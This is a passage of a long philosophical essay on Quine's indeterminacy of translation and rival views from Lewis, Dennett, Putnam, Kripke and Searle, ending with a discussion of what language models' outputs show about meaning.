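Lewis's commentators disagree about how much he relied on this idea. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* seeks a middle way between the standard view, which gives naturalness a large role, and Wolfgang Schwarz's view, which gives it a much smaller one. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis started with language only because Putnam had, and said it would be better to start with beliefs and desires. He referred readers to *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he applied the preference for natural properties to the content of thought.

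### Does naturalness only stipulate the answer?

Putnam could reply that a theory about eligibility, like a theory about causes, is just more words that need interpreting. Lewis again answered that the referents of our words have to *be* eligible, whatever theory anyone holds about them. He admitted that a determined sceptic could keep demanding an interpretation of Lewis's latest words and so never lose the debate, but he thought this showed only that the rules of debate favour sceptics.

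The reply is sound, but it does not explain why the real likenesses among things should influence what a word refers to. People did not decide that their words should refer to natural properties, and Lewis insisted that they could not have made it so by deciding. He argues that Putnam's conclusion is plainly false, so some constraint must exist, but this does not show that the constraint is naturalness. Lewis wrote only that he was inclined to favour naturalness, and many philosophers would look to causes instead. Quine, who was willing to say that nothing settles what words refer to, would not accept that the wilder interpretations are plainly wrong.

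Connecting naturalness with simplicity can make it look less arbitrary. Scientists prefer simple theories, and Lewis judged a theory's simplicity by how briefly one can state it in terms of natural properties. If the correct interpretation is the simplest one that fits the evidence, a preference for natural referents follows without any special rule for words. But Williams argues that this could make words refer determinately to the *wrong* things. A definition of rabbits in terms of quarks would be very long, so in a sufficiently complicated world, the simplest interpretation might make our theory only about numbers.

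Some philosophers also reject the ranking of properties that all this depends on. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to rebuild Lewis's accounts of several subjects, including reference, without perfectly natural properties.

### Dennett and successful prediction

Dennett began by comparing ways to predict what a thing will do. The laws of physics are enough to predict what a pot on a stove will do, but it is easier to predict an alarm clock by assuming that it will work as designed. The most practical way to predict a person or a good chess computer is to assume that they are rational, which Dennett called the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predicts that it will do whatever is reasonable given those beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, a system has beliefs if this method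 predicts its behaviour usefully and reliably. He thought that the patterns in behaviour that make such predictions succeed are real, so the observer does not invent the beliefs.

Two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a system's behaviour equally well. Dennett wrote that "there can always be a tie for first", and that no further evidence would break the tie (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In "Real Patterns" (1991), he allowed that the rivals might even make different predictions. Suppose two people each predict a friend's choices correctly nine times out of ten but are wrong on different days. Each can attribute the failures to carelessness or a bad mood. Dennett did not think there had to be a deeper fact about which of them had identified the friend's real beliefs.

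Dennett nevertheless expected serious ties between interpretations to be rare. In "True Believers" (1981), he discussed a thermostat with so few states that the same mechanism could control the temperature of a room or the level of water in a tank. Nothing inside it shows that its states are about heat. If it had several ways of sensing the room and several ways of warming it, it would have to be rebuilt before it could control a water tank. Each addition leaves fewer plausible descriptions of what its states are about. Dennett thought that a sufficiently complicated system would have only one workable interpretation in practice, although others would always be possible in principle.

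He also compared interpreters to codebreakers. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, the message "XQZ" could stand for "cat", "dog" or many other words, but a full page in the same cipher will almost certainly have only one sensible solution.

This is a good reason to expect accidental ties to disappear, but not systematic ones. If one observer thinks a dog waits at the door because it expects food and another because it expects its owner, they can resolve this accidental tie when the owner comes home without food. The argument from proxies gives a rule for reinterpreting every word, and the rule also applies to each new sentence, so a longer record of behaviour can't defeat the argument. Dennett could reply that a reinterpretation that never changes a prediction is the same interpretation in a more cumbersome notation, which is close to Davidson's view of temperature scales.

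### The speaker's mind or the interpreter's standards

One can test whether a constraint reflects the speaker or the interpreter by changing the interpreter and keeping the speaker the same. Suppose Karl utters the same sentence after every clap of thunder. One interpreter thinks that spirits cause thunder, and another is a meteorologist. If charity means attributing the interpreter's own beliefs to Karl, the first will think he is talking about spirits and the second about electrical discharges, a difference due entirely to the interpreters.

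Lewis offered a better version of charity. The interpreter asks whether a shared way of learning from experience would lead from her evidence to her beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. She should do the same for desires, with shared basic values in place of a shared way of learning. The meteorologist then won't credit Karl with a theory of electricity he has had no chance to learn. This removes much of the interpreter's influence, but she still relies on her own idea of good reasoning. Lewis accepted this and asked whether she ought to rely on an opinion she didn't hold.

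Some of the constraints have consequences that Karl's behaviour could prove wrong. An interpreter who thinks Karl fears lions will expect him to keep his children away from the waterhole, but he may take them there for a swim. If a creature moved at random, no one could find reasons for what it did. Lewis considered it an empirical claim that nearly all human beings have some system of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits his principles.

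No observation favours one interpretation over another that predicts exactly the same behaviour. If we use the principle of charity to choose a Karl who fears lions over a Karl who wants to die and has beliefs carefully adjusted to match, the principle is not serving as evidence. Lewis holds that such principles help to define belief and desire, so the adjusted states would not count as Karl's beliefs and desires at all. This is a reasonable account of our ordinary concepts, but it makes the result depend on them. Another community might have a word rather like "belief" with different standards of reasonableness, and Karl could then have one set of beliefs in our sense and another in theirs. Quine could accept this as another case in which what we say about a speaker depends on a choice made by the people describing him.

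In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), J. R. G. Williams tried to make the standards less dependent on the interpreter. In his version of radical interpretation, Karl's beliefs and desires are those that would make him most reasonable, judged by what a person in his position ought to believe and do rather than by anyone's opinion about it. This helps only if there are facts about what people ought to believe, and if those facts are definite enough to favor one interpretation over its close rivals. Williams also gave the interpreter firmer evidence. Karl's perceptions and intentions already have content from their biological functions before she considers his beliefs.

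## Do facts beyond verbal behaviour fix what a speaker means?

Quine allowed his linguist only evidence of what people are disposed to do in observable circumstances. Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about Karl, but the interpreter used them mainly to judge what Karl would reasonably believe and want. Other philosophers have looked for facts that bear on meaning more directly, in a speaker's surroundings, in the workings of his brain and in his own knowledge of what he means.

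### Water on Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. Some of its people speak what sounds like English and use "water" for the liquid in their lakes and taps. That liquid looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, which Putnam called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, a man on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they drank, such as that it is clear, has no smell and quenches thirst (Middlebury Prism, *What is the meaning of “meaning”?*).

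Putnam nevertheless held that Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. He thought people mean "water" to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around them, even if they don't yet know what makes two samples the same liquid. If a traveller had brought Oscar a cup of XYZ, Oscar would have called it water and been wrong. Putnam concluded that "meanings" are not in the head.

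One complaint about the example is that the two men could not be exact doubles, because a human body is mostly water. But the argument would work equally well with two similar-looking metals that neither man's body contains.

Oscar and his double would give the same verdict on "Water?" after seeing or tasting either liquid, so the sentence has the same stimulus meaning for both. Quine could accept that this stimulus meaning doesn't settle what "water" refers to, since he had argued the same about "gavagai". He and Putnam disagree about whether anything else settles it.

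A follower of Quine could offer a second translation of Oscar's word, on which "water" in 1750 applied to any liquid that looked and behaved like water, including XYZ, and came to apply only to H₂O when chemists changed how people used it. Both translations fit what Oscar said. They differ in what they imply he would have said if someone had explained the chemistry to him. He might have replied that XYZ was not water after all, or that there were two kinds of water. People took the second course with "jade", which still covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If Oscar's answer would have depended on how he heard the news, it is hard to see what would make one translation right.

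But suppose he would have firmly refused to call the new liquid water. This is a disposition to verbal behaviour, so Quine can count it as evidence. But the man's double has the same disposition. If a chemist told each man that the liquid in a cup was different from the liquid in the local lakes, each would say the cup held no water. The chemist could truthfully say this about XYZ on Earth and about H₂O on Twin Earth. One has to know what is in the lakes to work out which liquid each man's word excludes.

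Davidson could easily accept this, because he held that meaning depends on external causes. It is harder for Quine, who insisted on stimulation at the nerve endings. He could reply that a good translator takes the lakes into account when she chooses her words. Similarly, in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam says he would translate the Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. Quine would have liked that, but Putnam also thought that a lexicographer should treat the difference between the liquids as a difference in meaning, and the liquids differ whatever anyone's reasons for translating.

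Even if Putnam is right about water, his Twin Earth example doesn't show that "gavagai" refers to rabbits rather than to undetached rabbit parts, because both planets have rabbits wherever they have undetached rabbit parts.

### Names, histories and causes

A word's history might also help to fix its reference. In lectures in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name usually refers to whoever was first given it, because each speaker picks it up from an earlier one and means to use it in the same way. Suppose all someone believes about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem about the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose also that an unknown man called Schmidt really proved it, and Gödel stole the proof. Kripke thought the speaker's "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, and the speaker would have a false belief about him.

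Quine could again treat this as a fact about dispositions. If the speaker heard the whole story, he would probably say, "So Gödel didn't prove it." Historians who want to know whether "Mr Pitt" in an old letter refers to the father or the son, both prime ministers, look at when the writer lived and whom he knew. This evidence may also indicate what the writer would have said if asked which Pitt he meant.

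Davidson described a case in which two speakers have the same dispositions but different histories. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house and talks to his friends. Davidson held that it would mean nothing by "house", because it never learned the word from houses or from anyone who used it. A linguist who met the copy the next day would translate its remarks just as she would have translated Davidson's, so by Quine's standard its language lacks nothing. People's judgements about such a strange case are probably a poor guide to what meaning is, but they show that leaving history out can affect whether a speaker counts as meaning anything at all.

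Anyone who explains reference by causes has to say *which* cause a word refers to. When a man sees a rabbit and says "Gavagai", a long chain of causes leads to his remark. Davidson suggested that the relevant cause is the nearest one the speaker shares with his interpreter. The table applies this suggestion to some of the causes in the chain.

| Cause of the remark | Do the speaker and the linguist share it? |
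|---|---|
| The rabbit's parents | Yes |
| The rabbit | Yes |
| The rabbit's present stage | Yes |
| The patch of fur that both people can see | Yes |
| The light that reaches the speaker's eyes | No |
| The firing of the speaker's nerves | No |

Davidson's rule excludes the light and the nerves because the speaker and the linguist don't share them, and it excludes the rabbit's parents because they are further back in the causal chain. It leaves the rabbit, its present stage and the patch of fur. Taken strictly, the rule favours the fur, since that is where the light comes from. The linguist will say "rabbit" only because she finds rabbits more natural to talk about. This didn't trouble Davidson, who accepted that words could have more than one good scheme of reference.

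Causal theories of reference exclude some of Quine's alternatives. If abstract things cause nothing, then on these theories "gavagai" does not refer to rabbithood. The theories also count against most proxy functions, as they do against Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" to refer to cherries.

Fodor tried to separate a word's referent from its other causes by asking which connections depend on which. A horse on a dark night may cause someone to say "cow", but only because cows cause people to say it. Cows would still cause people to say "cow" if horses never did. This would explain why "cow" doesn't mean "cow, or horse in the dark". It doesn't rule out "rabbit" meaning "rabbit part", because nobody can respond to a rabbit without responding to some of its parts, and neither connection depends on the other in the way the horse's depends on the cow's. For that case, Fodor relied on his argument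 about "rabbit" and "ear".

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny defended a causal theory of reference but accepted that causes alone do not fix what a name refers to. They thought the person who introduces a name must also have some general category in mind, so that she is naming an animal and not its nose. Quine could then ask what makes it true that she has animals in mind and not stages of animals.

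On George's interpretation, Quine would not have joined the search for the right cause, because he didn't regard reference as a natural relation. George adds that Quine assumed this more than he defended it. Quine drew it from the fact that people say what a foreigner's word refers to by matching it with a word of their own. A causal theorist can agree that people do this and still think they are trying to match words that have the same referent. To defend that view, the causal theorist has to specify a relation that holds between "rabbit" and rabbits but not between "rabbit" and rabbit parts. Quine, who would still disagree, has to explain why people care about histories and surroundings that make no difference to how conversation goes.

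### A machine that looks up its replies

Two people with the same dispositions to verbal behaviour might still have very different brains. Quine called speakers of one language "dissimilar machines similarly programmed", but he thought these physical differences were irrelevant to meaning.

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that inner differences matter at least to whether behaviour is intelligent. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its designers have gone through every conversation that could be typed in that time and stored those in which one side replies like an ordinary person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the next.

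Nobody could build this machine, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument required only that the machine be possible in principle. He argued that two systems could be alike in everything they did and everything they *would* do, yet process information so differently that only one of them was intelligent. The machine's good sense would belong to the designers who chose its replies.

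One could object that the machine's behaviour is limited, since it cannot report whether it has just started to rain and cannot reply after an hour. Its designers could answer by adding a camera and storing longer conversations, which would make the machine even less practical but no more capable of thought.

A robot could also store stimulus meanings as a list. It would have a camera and a record of how one speaker of the "gavagai" language would answer every question after every possible stretch of coloured light. When someone asked "Gavagai?", the robot would look up the light it had just received and say "Evet", "Yok" or nothing. If the record were complete, the robot would have the same stimulus meanings as the speaker, so a translation manual that worked for him would work for the robot too.

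Quine thought behaviourism was optional in psychology, so he could agree with Block that the robot isn't intelligent and still translate its answers, as one can translate a recording. But if the language has a sentence for "It hurts", the robot can give a translatable answer to it even though nothing hurts. People who think a speaker must understand his words to mean anything by them will say that the robot means nothing, and that Quine has described only what its answers would mean if a person gave them.

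Block's machine gives a reason to doubt that good answers show understanding. Quine's argument concerns ordinary speakers, whom nobody doubts understand their language, and he held that even what they mean is not fixed. One can accept either conclusion and reject the other. Someone might deny that the machine understands anything but think that facts about a person's brain fix exactly what that person means. Someone else might think that the machine understands as well as anybody does, but that no fact settles whether anyone, including the machine, refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts.

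We could still learn something about reference from a speaker's inner workings. In the man's brain, some lasting condition presumably plays a part whenever he hears "gavagai", alone or in "white gavagai". The robot has no such condition, only a separate set of entries for each sentence. This difference, which we could never discover from their dispositions alone, is a good reason to treat "gavagai" as a word in the man's case and as a recurring noise in the robot's.

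Showing what the man's word refers to is a separate problem. Suppose scientists find that part of his brain stays active while a rabbit runs behind a bush and comes out the other side. This activity seems to track a rabbit, but it also tracks a succession of rabbit stages. If the brain does this by following the outline of a whole animal, the simplest account of the activity will mention rabbits, but Quine would again deny that simplicity shows the rival translations to be false.

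### Knowing what one means

In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory gives a version of Quine's story in which two linguists, who have written separate translation manuals, have a slow but enjoyable conversation with the same man. When they compare notes, one thinks the man was explaining his religion and the other thinks he was talking about particle physics. Gregory admits that this is a little exaggerated, but it raises the obvious question of why the man's own view of what he was talking about shouldn't count.

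In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), the American philosopher John Searle argued that it should. His argument goes as follows:

1. If only stimulation and verbal dispositions bear on meaning, there is no fact about whether a speaker means rabbit or rabbit stage by "rabbit".
2. This applies to one's own words as well as to other people's.
3. But I know that when I say "rabbit" I mean rabbit, and not rabbit stage.
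4. So something besides stimulation and verbal dispositions bears on meaning.

Searle agreed with Quine that indeterminacy follows from behaviourism, but took this to refute behaviourism. Simon Blackburn had made a similar complaint in 1984. Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* quotes him as saying that indeterminacy may trouble "the bleak physicalistic outsider", but not the speaker or the people he talks to.

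Searle also claimed that if the thesis were true, nobody could understand it. According to Gregory, Searle argued that people told there was no fact about whether "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" was the right translation would hear no difference between the two expressions. This objection is fairly weak, because English speakers say that a rabbit can live for years and that a momentary rabbit stage cannot. The expressions therefore differ in use, and a behaviourist can observe the difference. Quine denied only that anything makes one of them the right translation of "gavagai".

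Step 3 is harder to answer. Quine could not simply exempt the speaker's own language, because he held that one can translate English into English in perverse ways. He replied that in practice people take their own words at face value, which makes it trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

George explains that Quine thought this was more than an evasion because no one can stand outside every language and find that none of his words refers to anything in particular. On this reading, Quine accepts Searle's sentence "When I say 'rabbit', I mean rabbit", but doesn't think anyone discovers its truth by looking into his own mind.

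Searle had anticipated an appeal to face value, and Gregory quotes his reply that "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy", and that its face value is counterfeit if it suggests differences that behaviourism has ruled out. Gregory answers that a counterfeit requires something genuine to compare it with, and that Searle has assumed there are genuine meanings. People ask what a word means when communication breaks down, and stop once it works again. A hunter sent to spear two rabbits doesn't ask whether he should aim at rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Gregory suggests that when Searle looks inward, he notices his own disposition to translate each word as itself, because any other method would be tedious.

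This may explain why Searle would feel certain even if he were wrong, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Quine's reply also seems to leave something out. A person who doesn't know what a quokka is can say with confidence that "quokka" refers to quokkas. If knowing what one means were only a matter of taking words at face value, he would know what he meant by "quokka" as well as anyone. Quine would say that a zookeeper knows more because she can point quokkas out and answer questions about them. That is true, but these abilities are again dispositions to behave, and they fit quokka stages as well as quokkas.

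The reply may also concede too much. The philosopher Peter Hylton had defended Quine by saying that indeterminacy arises only in translation, not when people simply use their language. Hossein Khani objects that if my words have settled meanings for me, a foreigner's words have settled meanings for him. The linguist would then be trying to discover those meanings and could fail only through ignorance, so Chomsky would be right that translation is merely underdetermined. Quine wrote that speakers end the regress of languages "in practice", and Hossein Khani concludes from this that in theory it never ends.

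George's reading offers a way around this problem, since the foreigner can truly but trivially say in his own language that "gavagai" refers to gavagais. The linguist can translate "gavagais" as rabbits or as rabbit parts, so his sentence gives her no fact to discover. This position is consistent, but it is only as convincing as the claim that there is nothing more for the foreigner to know about his own meaning, a claim Searle denied.

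Hossein Khani proposes a different account of why people have authority over what they mean. He borrows it from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who noticed that people apply words like "believes" and "means" to others by observing them, but to themselves without observing anything. Learning these words includes learning both uses, and a community treats what people say about their own meaning as correct unless there is reason not to. This explains the difference between speaker and observer without requiring settled meanings for the speaker to know. Searle would probably object that it explains the conventions of conversation but not the speaker's knowledge of what they mean.

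George also makes a criticism that affects the whole contrast between verbal behaviour and facts beyond it. Stimulus meaning depends on assent, and he argues that Quine never said what assent is. It can't be inner agreement, because others can't observe that. Quine once suggested the activity of certain muscle fibres, but those are usually hidden too, and they may be arranged differently in different people. If assent is just an utterance or gesture, something has to make that utterance or gesture count as assent. Quine's tests help a linguist find the word for "yes", but they don't explain what assent is.

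George thinks the most natural way to define assent is as whatever a correct manual translates as "Yes". But a manual is correct only if it fits speakers' stimulus meanings, and those depend on what counts as assent, so the definition is circular. Late in life Quine judged manuals by how smoothly conversation went, but George objects that Quine never explained what smoothness was. A critic like Searle could say that Quine had always relied on the ordinary idea of agreement as a state of mind. George concludes, more cautiously, that nobody can describe behaviour as evidence about meaning without already deciding what some of it means.

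### 68 + 57

An argument that doesn't rely on behaviourism also challenges the speaker's certainty. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this answer agrees with what she meant by "plus" in the past. Perhaps she meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

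| Problem | If "plus" means plus | If "plus" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 + 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

All her past answers fit both rules. The sceptic doesn't seriously believe that she meant quus, but he asks her to point to the fact that makes this false, and he lets her look anywhere, including inside her own mind. Kripke wrote that even God could not find the answer there. The sceptic begins with the past because he needs words with settled meanings to state his problem. But if no fact settled what she meant then, the same is true of what she means now.

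She might say she had a method in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, putting them together and counting the result. The sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant count or "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case the result is 5. Any further rule she offers will need interpreting too. She might instead recall an image, or a special feeling that came with the plus sign. Kripke answered that even if she had a peculiar headache whenever she thought of addition, she could not work out from it whether to answer 125 or 5.

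A better answer is that she was disposed to say 125. Kripke had two main objections. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and a rule that departs from addition only for those numbers would fit everything she would ever say. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the 1, she will answer 115. We want to say that she means plus and got the sum wrong, but if her dispositions fixed her meaning, 115 would be right.

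The two sceptical arguments therefore treat dispositions differently. Quine argues that rival translations fit all of a speaker's dispositions. Plus and quus do not both fit the dispositions of a woman who would answer 125, unless a translator also reinterprets her other words. Kripke must also claim that meaning determines what she *ought* to answer, and that no disposition can do this. That objection threatens Quine less because he considered some translation manuals better than others, and a manual on which she means addition and occasionally slips is plainly better than one on which she follows a rule nobody would teach.

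Kripke compared his sceptic with Quine. He noted that Quine relied on behaviourism from the start, and suggested that if no access to a speaker's mind can show whether she means plus or quus, the same may hold for whether she means rabbits or rabbit stages. If so, Searle has to say what he finds when he looks inward, as well as reject behaviourism. A mental picture of a rabbit wouldn't settle the question, because it is equally a picture of the rabbit's present stage and of its visible parts.

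Surroundings don't help much with "plus" either, since numbers don't cause anyone to say anything. Lewis's preference for natural referents works better here than it did with rabbits, because addition is much simpler to define than quaddition. He thought rabbit stages were almost as eligible as rabbits.

Some philosophers answer the sceptic by denying that meaning has to consist in anything else. On this view, which Hossein Khani calls non-reductionist, it is a basic fact that "green" means green, although the word could have meant something different, and the speaker can know this fact directly. Kripke considered a reply of this kind and found it mysterious, because a finite mind would have to be in a state that somehow covered infinitely many sums. His complaint is fair, but the sceptic's demand is also strong. He asks for a fact that fixes meaning and rejects any fact that already involves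 meaning. If he never finds one, perhaps meaning can't be explained in other terms. Searle could give the same reply, but it doesn't explain why two people who are physically alike, in surroundings that are alike, should always mean the same thing.

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for the fact and instead describe when people *say* that someone means plus. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop if she starts to answer 5. This is quite close to Quine's late view that a translation manual is good if conversation goes smoothly. It also faces the same difficulty as before, because a community has only worked out a finite number of sums, and the sceptic can ask what all of its members meant by "plus".

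## What do a language model's outputs show about what it means?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of human writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It produces an answer one piece at a time. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training in conversation. Most people who wonder what a chatbot means have only its answers to go on, so they are in much the same position as Quine's linguist.

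Unlike the speaker in Quine's thought experiment, the chatbot answers in English, so its users don't have to work out whether "Evet" or "Yok" means "yes". They are tempted to adopt a translation manual that pairs every word with itself, on which the chatbot's "rabbit" means rabbit.

### Taking a model's English at face value

In "Ontological Relativity", Quine accepted that people normally translate a neighbour's words into the same words, unless this would make the neighbour sound absurd. They have good reason to do this with neighbours, because a neighbour learned "red" from people who could see what he was looking at and corrected his mistakes. A model trained only on text instead learned how people use "red" in sentences.

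In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ask whether each word ChatGPT uses means what it would mean in a chat with a friend. They think two friends can rely on each other's use of "apple" because both have seen and eaten apples, even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a sour green one. They don't think people can rely on a chatbot like this yet, and they take Quine's "gavagai" example to show that sharing words doesn't guarantee sharing concepts.

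Shared words can hide a difference between people too. If someone pours juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one, a young child will think the tall glass holds more. The child and the adults around her use "more" in the same way most of the time, so nobody notices the difference until a case like this comes up. Rane and colleagues point out that an adult and a child might then struggle to agree on how to share the juice fairly. They expect similar trouble for anyone who tries to give an AI system human values before checking that it has human concepts.

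Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, which had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow because all the wolves in its training pictures were in snow. He compares this mistake to the inscrutability of reference, but a few more pictures would reveal the mistake, as the table shows.

| Picture | If the label goes with wolves | If it goes with snow | If it goes with undetached wolf parts |
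|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf in snow | "Wolf" | "Wolf" | "Wolf" |
| A wolf on grass | "Wolf" | Not "wolf" | "Wolf" |
| A dog in snow | Not "wolf" | "Wolf" | Not "wolf" |

Quine's problem was that no picture can show whether a word means wolves or undetached wolf parts. Better tests could, however, find most of the mismatches that worry Rane and colleagues.

Rane and colleagues hold that people should judge mutual understanding by shared concepts, not by linguistic performance. Yet their research goal is conversation with AI that is "functionally equivalent" to conversation among humans. This is a standard of performance, and it is close to Quine's late test of smooth conversation. If a chatbot met that standard in every possible conversation, they would need to explain what could still make its concepts different from ours.

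### Asking a model "Rabbit?"

A model that takes only text never receives light or sound from a rabbit. Someone could type "A rabbit has just run past", ask "Rabbit?", and get a yes. But the typed sentence gives the same kind of help as the bystander who points at a half-seen animal and says "Gavagai", and the linguist wanted to discount that help. If she discounted it here, she would have nothing left to test.

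She could still compare sentences with each other, as Quine's Martian did with "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man", by describing hundreds of people to the model and checking whether its verdicts on the two sentences ever differ. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, the part of meaning that concerns relations between expressions, from referential semantics, the part that connects words with things in the world. A text-only model's answers are much better evidence of the inferential part than of the referential part.

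Many current models also accept pictures, so an observer could try Quine's test on them. For example, she might show a model a photograph of a goat in a field, ask "Rabbit?", and get a no. If she then showed it a photograph of a rabbit in the same field and got a yes, the second photograph would belong, by Quine's definition, to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for that model.

In some ways the test is easier to run on a model than on a person. The stimulation is a grid of coloured dots, which the observer can store, repeat exactly and give to a second copy of the model. Quine worried that two people never share receptors, but this problem does not arise between copies of one model. It arises only when the observer compares the model's stimulations with her own.

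Quine's modulus is the maximum length of a stimulation. For a language model, it becomes the amount of conversation that counts as the present stimulation. If one photograph shows a rabbit running towards a bush and the next shows only the bush, the model can take the rabbit into account only if the observer shows it both photographs in the same conversation. A full description of a stimulus meaning would therefore have to give the modulus in pictures and words instead of seconds, and name the version of the model instead of the date.

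Chance also affects the answers, so a single change from no to yes isn't enough to show that a picture prompted the yes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) explains that a model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one partly at random. Suppose a model says yes to a clear picture of a rabbit 99% of the time and to a picture of a goat 1% of the time. If an observer shows it the goat and then the rabbit, it will answer no and then yes, as expected, in about 98% of trials (0.99 × 0.99). But if a blurred picture gets a yes half the time, showing it twice will also produce a no and then a yes in a quarter of trials, even though the picture is the same.

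A model can have dispositions even if its answers to the same question vary, just as a loaded die tends to land on six even though it sometimes lands on two. To measure these dispositions, the observer has to repeat each question many times and record how often she gets a yes, instead of sorting stimulations into two classes.

### Changes of instruction and wording

Instructions are harder to deal with. The company that runs a chatbot usually gives it some before the user types anything. An instruction to answer only when certain would make the model withhold a verdict in some cases where it would otherwise say yes, and an instruction to play a game in which "yes" means "no" would swap the two halves of every stimulus meaning. A human speaker can play the same game, but the linguist assumes that the speaker also has an ordinary way of talking. It is less clear which of a model's ways of answering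 is ordinary. The observer could list the instructions along with the model's version and the length of the modulus, but then the model has a separate stimulus meaning for each set of instructions. If its verdicts on clear pictures stay the same under all but the oddest instructions, she can reasonably speak of a single disposition.

Suppose the model is shown a photograph and answers yes to "Is this animal a rabbit?" but no to "Is there a rabbit in this picture?" Quine's definition gives each sentence its own stimulus meaning, so a strict follower of Quine could conclude that the two are not synonymous for the model and that a manual taking both at face value is wrong. An interpreter who relies on charity could say that the model means the usual thing by both and has made a mistake. A mistake is the better explanation if the answers conflict only on this photograph. But if they conflict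 on most photographs, taking both sentences at face value no longer helps predict the model's answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, cite studies from 2021 and 2023 to support their claim that models are often inconsistent in what they seem to know or believe. Those studies are too old to show how consistent current models are. Lederman and Mahowald also explain why consistency matters to interpretationism, the kind of view Davidson and Dennett held, on which a system has beliefs if they explain its behaviour well. They imagine telling a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French, and we can easily predict these answers by supposing that it believes what it was told.

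A model's fabrications can fit this pattern too. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its other answers about Lu contradicted each other wildly, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would explain very little. If its answers on every subject were that inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

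### Do the outputs mean anything?

Quine's arguments support doubt that any fact settles exactly what a chatbot's outputs mean, but not doubt that they mean anything at all. They support the same doubt equally for human speech. The argument from proxies applies to any names and predicates, whoever produces them, so if it shows that nothing settles what a chatbot's "rabbit" refers to, it shows the same about the user's.

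Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs mean nothing, because words get their meaning partly from speakers' intentions and models can't have intentions of the right kind. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Although her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, most people would judge that she said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps to determine what she said.

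They extend this from ambiguous words to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves, and any number of conventions could give them one, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The intention need not be conscious. Sita's thought about the flying animal only has to lead her to say "bat".

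According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing like this happens in a language model. The program breaks text into pieces that often aren't words, gives each piece a number and calculates which piece is likely to come next. Engineers can train the same kind of program on images or proteins, and its calculations don't indicate whether the numbers stand for text, images or proteins. Sita might choose between several ways of expressing the same belief, but a model's random choices can lead it to give contradictory answers to one question.

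They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means when a chatbot produces the sentence "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Readers give the sentence an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as they could with a trail in the sand that an ant had accidentally left in the shape of a sentence. The pretence is useful because the natural reading of the chatbot's sentence is true and may teach readers something.

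One detail of their argument is doubtful, namely that a model represents "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or sport. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that this was true of earlier systems. The transformer, the design behind current chatbots, starts with one set of numbers for each word and then adjusts them to the words around it.

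By a behavioural standard, the sentence about flying mammals isn't ambiguous either. If a user asked whether this kind of bat has wings or a handle, the chatbot would almost certainly answer that it has wings, and Quine would find out what Sita meant in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more convincing about cases where the context doesn't help. Suppose a user asks for the first line of a story and the model produces "A bat is stuck in the window." If it continued the story a hundred times, half the continuations might mention wings and half a handle. The model's dispositions when it produced the line would then favour neither meaning, whereas a human author would usually have had one in mind. Grindrod mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later events can settle what a word referred to. On that proposal, the line is about an animal if the story later mentions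 wings.

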